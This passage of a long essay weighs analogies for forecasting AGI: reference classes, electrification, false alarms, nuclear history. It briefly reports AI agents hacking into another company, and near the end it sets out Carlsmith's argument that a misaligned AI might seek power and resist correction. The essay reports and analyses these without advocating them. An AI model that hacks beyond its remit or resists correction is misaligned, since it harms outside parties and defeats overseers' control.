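The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes, and the base rate depends on which one the forecaster chooses. A railway tunnel, for example, is both a rail project and a tunnel. If its estimated cost is £1 billion, Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns imply a final cost of £1.45 billion using the rail class and £1.34 billion using the class for bridges and tunnels.

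A narrower class, of railway tunnels only, would fit better but contain fewer projects, so its average would be less reliable. Sometimes a narrow class contains no projects at all. For example, nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so some researchers recommend comparing fusion with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. That is reasonable, but it requires forecasters to judge which kinds of novelty matter.

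The choice is much harder for AGI. If building AGI counts as a software project, a forecaster should expect it to overrun. Cantarelli and colleagues cite an average cost overrun of 73% for information technology projects. If the schedule overran by the same percentage, a company that planned to finish in two years would take about three and a half.

AGI might instead be a general-purpose technology, one that many industries eventually adopt, like electricity. In that case, the main economic effects could come decades after the first working system. Or AGI might be more like the arrival of a new intelligent species. The obvious precedent is our own species, whose spread was disastrous for many other animals.

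These answers are partly compatible because they concern different things: when developers will finish, when the economy will change, and who will be in control afterwards. AGI could arrive late, spread slowly and still be dangerous. But the classes conflict over control, because people have generally kept control of their technologies, while other animals have not controlled humans. Even when Davidson considered only the date of AGI, different classes gave different starting probabilities.

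The number of cases also varies. There are many thousands of completed software projects, far fewer general-purpose technologies, and only one species with human intelligence whose rise we can study in detail. A forecaster who thinks the species comparison is the most relevant therefore has the least data.

Software projects run late partly because their planners are too optimistic. The same optimism affects AI companies forecasting their own products, so the analogy passes Bartha's test for them, and their leaders' predictions have tended to come true late. The analogy fails for outside forecasters, who have recently expected too little progress, so there is no good reason to add the same delay to their dates.

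### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Robin Hanson has applied the outside view to AI by treating it as a possible next jump in the growth of the world economy, after farming and industry. The argument does not depend on the details of any AI system, which is an advantage if those details are hard to predict. But it generalises from very few earlier jumps, and they may have had little in common with AI.

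Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people often describe mere reasoning by analogy as reference-class forecasting. He thinks a proper reference class needs a larger sample and an especially close match. Flyvbjerg's rail projects meet that standard far better than the history of economic growth does.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had heard people use "outside view" for extending trends, deferring to surveys, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. Some people called Cotra's model an outside view, and others called it an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought the rest benefited from the term's good reputation without deserving it.

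Kokotajlo also rejects the argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI arrive. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had already arrived many times.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that misuse is a weak reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader kept the terms, using them to mean reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

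### What carries over to AGI

The experiments support finding several analogies before trusting one, and writing down the differences as well as the similarities. Forecasters could adopt both habits for AGI. The experiments do not show how accurate the resulting forecasts would be, because Green and Armstrong's experts had seen how other pay disputes and takeovers ended, while the development of AGI has no past outcomes to learn from.

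Their results allow a rough estimate of how far a good analogy should move a forecast. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time, or odds of 0.39 to 1, and structured analogies raised this to 46%, or 0.85 to 1. The analogies therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.2. The most successful group was right 60% of the time, which gives a factor of 3.9. Someone who gave AGI by 2036 a 20% chance, and then found an equally good analogy in its favour, would move to about 35%, or 49% with the larger factor. Analogies for AGI should probably move a forecast less, because they match less closely.

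Reference-class forecasting is more useful for the parts of an AGI forecast that have many precedents, such as the construction of data centres and power plants. Flyvbjerg warns that suitable classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, but power plants are a familiar technology. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average delays of 23% for transport projects and 74% for hydroelectric ones. A plant planned to take four years would take almost five with the transport delay and almost seven with the hydroelectric one. If a forecast of AGI by 2030 depends on electricity from such a plant, the forecaster should allow for that delay.

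## The comparison with electricity

If AGI is a general-purpose technology, its best-documented precedent is the electrification of American factories. Economic historians know how long it took and why, and people who expect AI to change the economy over decades often cite it.

### Why factories gained so late

Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical electric lamp in 1879 and opened a power station in New York in 1882. By the end of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth in manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War, about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

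In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand near the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's account, this produced almost no measurable gain.

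The gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them. But this meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David suggested that computers might be going through the same delay as electric motors. US productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, for roughly a decade, so his comparison did well in its first test. But in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the paper, David had warned against taking the comparison too literally.

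### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will take decades to transform the economy and society. They describe this as their median outcome but give no probabilities. (They have argued elsewhere that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy.)

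They divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages. The AI examples below come mostly from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, and the factory examples apply David's history to the same stages:

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in programming | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electromagnetism, alternating current | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
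| Products | Motors and power stations | AI code editors | Turning a capable model into something useful |
| Early adoption | One motor in place of the steam engine | People making simple apps for themselves | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | New buildings, with a motor on each machine | Software tailored to each user | Reorganisation, regulation and coordination |

Confusing these stages can make AI seem to spread faster than it does. When OpenAI adds a model to ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people can use it the same day, but most might not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

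OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. This partly supports the other side, because a software update got around habits that had seemed slow to change, while factory owners had no similarly quick way to remove their overhead shafts.

Adaptation is harder to speed up, because it often requires many organisations to change together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. An AI that discovers drugs faster does not shorten the years of clinical trials that follow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the drug example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and add that people should try to make the trials faster too.

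Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, so companies and governments can intervene at many points. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. An AI might be able to design a medical experiment, for example, without having permission to run it on patients. On this view, reaching AGI in a laboratory would not suddenly endanger anyone, because people would still decide what the system was allowed to do.

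Normal technologies can still cause harm. During the Industrial Revolution, hand weavers worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages as power looms took over their trade, according to the IMF's magazine (2025).

### Three differences from electricity

Unlike electricity, AI does not need a new network of wires. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. They already had suitable devices and could start for free. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index* report (2025).

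However, the factories David described were slow mainly because owners who had electricity still needed to rebuild before it made them much more productive. Better delivery removes the delay that farms faced, but not this one. Anthropic expects AI to follow the older pattern on a shorter timescale.

A more important difference is that AI may help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to an organisation and solve the problems that hold up its deployment. Companies regularly hire people without reorganising, and an AI that could join a team in the same way would require much less adaptation than today's tools do.

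This would speed up changes within a company more than changes that need outside permission or physical tests. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some 20 years to develop, with slow trials on real roads. An AI could quickly redesign a company's accounts department if that work resembles chess, but would take longer if every mistake involves a real customer.

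*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, goes further. It predicts that AI will start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and will become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what it can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are outside the AI system, so improving its design would not remove them. A more capable AI cannot make a regulator approve a drug without a trial, for example, though it might produce better evidence or persuade the regulator to change the rules.

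AI can also do harm before it spreads widely. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for deliberate misuse, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well hospitals, power grids and other likely targets can withstand attacks.

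Accidents do not depend on wide adoption either. The agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 were running inside OpenAI. AI developers are also among the first to use their own systems for difficult work, including AI research. If AI became dangerous during that research, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that someone can accept the first without the second. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, broadly agrees with them about the economy but not about the risks. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly is therefore a reason to expect economic upheaval to come later, but only a weak reason to expect less danger.

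### What the authors say now

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis since 2025, when they barely discussed self-improving AI and thought researchers were nowhere close to building it. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improvement. In November, he and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani in announcing a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improving AI.

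They still expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Given the exception for a discontinuity, both sides can agree that ordinary improvements in AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies and still disagree about whether a self-improving AI is coming. The history of electricity does not help answer that question, because electric motors were not self-improving.

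### More use than output

People have started using AI quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months because it counted people who were trying it out of curiosity, and they noted that growth then slowed sharply. The slowdown did not last, although weekly user counts can still include people who ask only one question a week.

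The share of US employees who use AI at work has also grown, from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, according to Anthropic's report. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support, according to a study of Python code described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

The share of work that involves AI is much smaller than the share of people who use it. Narayanan's slides put AI use at 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, when about 40% of American adults used it. If AI cut the time needed for that work by a quarter, it would save between 0.1 and 0.9% of all working hours. Even the higher figure would be hard to detect in national statistics if the gain were spread over several years. These estimates are at least a year old, and AI has become much more useful since then.

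OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, which suggests that people are using AI for more than curiosity. But even if American customers had paid all of it, that would be only about 0.3% of US output, which exceeds $30 trillion a year. Customers may gain far more than they pay, so revenue is a poor measure of what AI contributes to output.

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign yet of a surge. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, partly because businesses were building AI infrastructure. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

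AI may affect employment before it raises productivity across the economy. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Productivity gains are measurable in narrow tasks, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence for gains across the whole economy "early and mixed".

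### From writing code to releasing software

Software is a good place to look for the missing gains, because programmers adopted AI early and rarely need new buildings or regulatory approval. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their work changed.

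With all the tools combined, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Across four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

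The study found much the same pattern for different generations of tools. Automatic completion raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by another 20%, even though the agents increased the number of lines written by 741%. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it left out software that companies write for their own use.

The researchers explain this with "weak links". AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. The study estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. As a simplified example, suppose that code *C* and human work *H* matter equally, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

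(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Raising code by 180% increases output by 24%, and unlimited code increases it by 26%. But if AI also doubles what people achieve in reviewing and releasing software, output more than doubles. The same model can therefore support both sides, because progress is slow while people limit output but can become fast soon after AI starts doing their part of the work.

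### Reading AI on electricity's clock

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares the timing of electricity, computing, the internet and AI. For electricity, it counts 14 years from the breakthrough of 1879–82 to what it considers the first usable product, the power line from Niagara Falls in 1896. Computing took six years, from the microprocessor in 1971 to the first popular home computers in 1977. AI also took about six, from AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. The next step, from a usable product to a mass standard such as the IBM PC in 1981 or ChatGPT in 2022, took about four years.

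These intervals depend on which events one chooses. GPT-2 was useful to few people outside AI research. If ChatGPT was the first usable product, AI took ten years to produce one, and the apparent speed-up since electricity is much smaller.

The choice also changes the forecast. Suppose the surge in factory productivity began in about 1921, which is 39 years after Edison's power station and 25 years after the Niagara line:

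| Starting point for AI | Matching event for electricity | Productivity surge from AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Niagara line, 1896 | 2044 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Edison's power station, 1882 | 2051 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Edison's power station, 1882 | 2061 |

Even someone who fully accepts the analogy should therefore be unsure of the date by at least 17 years. It is also possible that GDP growth will barely change, as Narayanan and Kapoor say happened with the internet.

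If AlexNet corresponds to Edison's power station, 2026 corresponds to 1896, when few factories used electric motors. The analogy would therefore lead us to expect unremarkable productivity growth now. People who think AI is overrated would expect the same. *AI 2027* is also consistent with such growth, because it predicts upheaval only after AI has automated much of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, too, expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. The 2.1% figure thus does little to show which view is right.

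The time software companies take to adapt would be more informative. If releases caught up with the increase in coding within two or three years, that would be evidence against a delay of decades, at least in digital work. If releases still lagged far behind in the 2030s, despite much better AI, the comparison with electricity would look much stronger.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver devised the ten-level Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

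The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, which level AI would reach by 2040. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Opinion moved towards the comparison with electricity. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8. But about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

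In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, 28 years after AlexNet. Twenty-eight years after Edison's power station, electricity had not yet produced its surge in factory productivity. The experts therefore seem to accept the comparison for the size of AI's effects but expect them to arrive sooner.

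The experts' forecasts for AGI are more cautious. On average, they gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance by 2040, while the panel's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not directly comparable, but some of the experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI. They also answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, so their current estimates may be higher.

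## Coffee, overpopulation and the nuclear chain reaction as examples

The comparison with electricity draws on decades of well-documented history, but many arguments about AI rely on a single episode. Sceptics point out that past fears about coffee and about mass starvation from overpopulation did not come true. People who worry about AI reply that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power just before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The coffee and Rutherford stories are more complicated than people make them sound, and even an accurate example is weak evidence on its own.

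### Coffee and overpopulation

According to the blogger Algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Charles II of England did fear coffee-houses, and in December 1675 he issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, which gave them twelve days to close. Ellis explains that the king objected to the customers rather than the drink. He complained that tradesmen wasted working hours there and that "Idle and disaffected persons" spread false reports about his government.

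Charles had some reason to worry. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that people organising in coffee-houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The Glorious Revolution removed Charles's brother from the throne 13 years after the proclamation.

Overpopulation is a better example for sceptics because the forecast had a date. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the idea that the population would outgrow what the Earth could support, causing mass starvation and collapse during the 1970s. Ben Landau-Taylor points out in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) that food is far more abundant today than it was then.

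Ehrlich was wrong about how many people the Earth could feed, but that error has no obvious connection to whether people can control an advanced AI. The comparison fails Bartha's test for analogies because the main similarity between the two cases is that people worried about them.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Rutherford spoke to the British Association on 11 September 1933. Two days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported him as saying that experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine". The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used the story to warn against calling superintelligence impossible. In his version, Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, and Szilard discovered how they could work less than 24 hours later.

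But Rutherford was describing experiments that split atoms by firing protons at them, which used far more energy than they released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares this to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory to fuel an engine. Accounts of the speech also differ. Badash (1986) gives a version limited to the means and knowledge of the time, which was correct, but a 1939 biography has Rutherford adding the mistaken prediction that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

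Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played this down to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* mentions his fear that the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast, so it is not evidence that experts misjudge what is possible.

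The 24-hour interval is also doubtful. Jardine explains in *A Point of View* that Szilard told two versions of the story. In one, the idea came to him on 12 September, as soon as he read about the speech. In the other, he worried about the problem for weeks and found the answer in early October, which Jardine considers more plausible. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* says he attended the speech, but Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him away.

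Szilard had also not worked out how to release the energy. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that Szilard's 1934 patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, although Jardine quotes a passage about explosions. One of the patent's proposed reactions relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had detected. Nuclear fission, the missing piece, was discovered in late 1938, and Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent before then.

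Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was therefore like Dreyfus's: he said too much about methods nobody had found yet.

Enrico Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction are a clearer example. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* uses this story to argue that AI is dangerous. It recounts that Fermi responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" and, when asked what he meant, said there was a remote possibility, about 10%. Fermi and Szilard later achieved a controlled chain reaction. The 10% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but one outcome does not show that Fermi judged badly.

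### What one example can prove

Alexander compares the coffee argument to saying that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish. He then notices that he had liked Russell's argument about Rutherford, which has the same form, and tries to work out what such examples could prove.

One possibility is that these examples serve as existence proofs. Coffee shows that a fear can be exaggerated, and Rutherford shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible. This refutes anyone who claims to be certain, but few people do. It need not make anyone much less confident, just as you can be very sure you won't win the lottery even though somebody does.

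People may also use an example as a reminder of a base rate. Someone who hears about coffee may remember the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that people often worry without good reason. But people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Similarly, experts have been wrong to call some inventions impossible but right about others, such as perpetual motion machines. The reminder is useful only if we know which mistake is more common. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown which is, and thinks that requiring people to show it would rule out more than 90% of public debate.

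Finally, the example could be a sample from all past warnings. Its value then depends on how someone chose it. Suppose you think it equally likely that 50% or 90% of past warnings were false. If you pick one at random and it turns out to be false, the probability that 90% were false rises from 50% to 64%.

But suppose a sceptic looks through 20 warnings for a false one. If 90% of warnings are false, the sceptic is almost certain to find one. If only 50% are false, the chance is 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is still over 99.999%. Finding a false warning this way therefore leaves your estimate where it started, at 50%. The same applies to searching for a mistaken expert and finding Rutherford.

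### Apocalypses that fade

Landau-Taylor's case for scepticism is much stronger because it relies on a repeated pattern. He finds no widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. Since then, people have feared bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. Szilard himself added to the list in 1950, when he popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs" that would leave deadly radiation for years. Nobody built one, and the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth.

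In each case, according to Landau-Taylor, intellectuals first describe something that would end civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists repeat these accounts without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

If predictions of apocalypse always find an audience, the popularity of fears about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. AI could still be dangerous, and Landau-Taylor accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time. He objects to jumping from "possible in principle" to "soon", and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

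Not everything on the list is a failed forecast. Predictions about the effects of a large nuclear war, for example, remain untested because no such war has happened. Other warnings can look like false alarms afterwards because people acted on them. During the 1970s most wealthy countries required industry to reduce pollution, and manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

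Some warnings were also partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, so Baldwin was right to be alarmed, though he overestimated the destruction. Algon33 adds that machines did put textile workers out of work and that books did make people worse at memorising poems, though he thinks the benefits were greater. These examples are good evidence that warnings about technology can have value. They give less support to forecasts of extinction, because people who were right about the kind of harm often exaggerated its size.

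### What a fair count would require

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the risk and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

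Only four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Of all the cases examined, about a third were real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation, such as a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

This is strong evidence that critics call too many things false alarms, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. The study left out unregulated scares and counted an alarm as false only if there was good evidence of safety, which is often hard to get. For example, a regulator who wrongly bans a drug may never find out, because nobody takes it afterwards.

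A fair count would start with the warnings themselves, not with complaints about them. Researchers would need to choose the warnings by a fixed rule, without looking at the outcomes, and record what each one predicted and by when. They would also need to judge whether people had prevented the harm, and include technologies that nobody warned about. If 20% of technologies with a warning caused serious harm, compared with 2% of those without one, most warnings would be false alarms, but a technology with a warning would still be ten times as likely to cause harm.

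### Extinction leaves no record

For extinction, even a complete count of past predictions would be misleading, because nobody survives to record a correct one. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Half of them face a 50% chance of extinction over the next century, the other half face none, and people on all of them predict extinction. A century later, about 750 planets still have inhabitants. Historians on each of these planets can truthfully write that every prediction of extinction there has failed, although about 250 of the planets had faced a 50% chance of it.

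Survival is still some evidence of safety, since dangerous planets make up a third of the survivors, down from half of the original planets. Some philosophers reject this inference because nobody could have observed their own extinction. Survival is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. If the dangerous planets had faced only a 1% chance of extinction, they would still make up 49.7% of the survivors.

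Sceptics could instead count disasters that leave survivors, which do not have this problem, but that record is less reassuring. Alexander points out that the overpopulation forecasts predicted mass death, not extinction, and that the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS did cause mass death.

### Alarms that come too early

People who warn about a danger before it arrives will seem wrong until it does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor who warns that an experimental drug might be unsafe at 100 mg, then at 250 mg, then at 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, stops listening, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Some opponents of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, argued like the patient when they said that people had worried about smaller AI systems too, and those had turned out to be safe.

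For example, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI will never become dangerous and a 50% chance that it will do so at one of the next ten levels of capability, each equally likely. The danger could be at any level not yet reached, so your estimates change like this:

| Levels passed safely | Chance that AI becomes dangerous later | Chance that it does so at the next level |
|---|---|---|
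| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |

After three false alarms, the sceptic is right that AI is less likely to become dangerous at all. But the next level is riskier than the first was, because fewer levels remain at which the danger could appear. People who warn about AI should accept the fall in overall probability, shown in the middle column, rather than keep adding levels to the end of the list to avoid it.

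The result is different when the risk does not grow at each step. Alexander gives the example of someone who warns before every election that the winning party may set up a dictatorship. At first, you think this person's estimate of the risk is as likely to be right as an estimate close to zero. If the person gives a 90% chance each time, then after three normal terms the probability that their estimate is right falls to 0.1%. If they give a 2% chance each time, it falls only to 48.5%. A false alarm should therefore reduce trust in a forecaster more when the forecast was more confident.

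Alexander thinks AI is more like the drug, and would be surprised if it could never hack important systems. The agents that broke into another company in the summer of 2026 have since shown that AI can do at least some serious hacking.

### How often technologies jump

People also cite nuclear weapons as an example of sudden progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends to find out how unusual such jumps were. It looked for events that clearly added more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have, and found ten, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and an Egyptian pyramid.

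Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Thirty-two percent of the trends contained at least one jump this large. But AI Impacts had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. The average was 0.001 large jumps per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. The AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that being four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

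A large jump may have little practical effect. The 1858 steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in size but lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power. However, jumps often came with a lasting change in the pace of progress. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

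The best-known nuclear analogy for AI involves a single pile of nuclear material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that Yudkowsky and others have in mind how such a pile goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more material is added. If each fission causes 0.9 more on average, one fission leads to a total of ten, counting the first. At 0.99 the total is 100, and above 1 the reaction can keep growing.

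Self-improving AI might behave like a nuclear chain reaction if each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size. This argument rests on a shared structure, and the historical trend in explosives is not evidence for it. Testing it would require measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR has begun to do.

### Lessons from nuclear history

AI governance researchers use the nuclear comparison mainly to design policies, not to estimate probabilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

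Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies develop most of it, and that it is harder to monitor than uranium. There is also less agreement about its dangers than there was about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Some researchers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rival countries might threaten each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for mistakes to avoid. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason.

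The philosopher Toby Ord also warns that Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, despite tight security. If secrets leak in the same way from an AI developer that leaves its safety research until just before building a powerful system, it may find rivals close behind and little time left for that research.

These lessons do not depend on AI being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, nor do they show that it is. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and cannot know how else it might have gone.

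Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns against simple comparisons in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, which notes that Sam Altman cited the agency as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. But countries did not establish it until 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and they adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. If countries started work on an AI agency in 2027 and took as long, it would open in 2039, later than many forecast dates for AGI.

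## Carlsmith's estimate and the case for AI takeover

People who fear an AI takeover can make a structural argument instead of relying on historical examples. The best-known attempt to quantify that argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together.

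The central idea is that power helps with almost any goal. An AI with the wrong goal could therefore have reasons to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### From six premises to 5%

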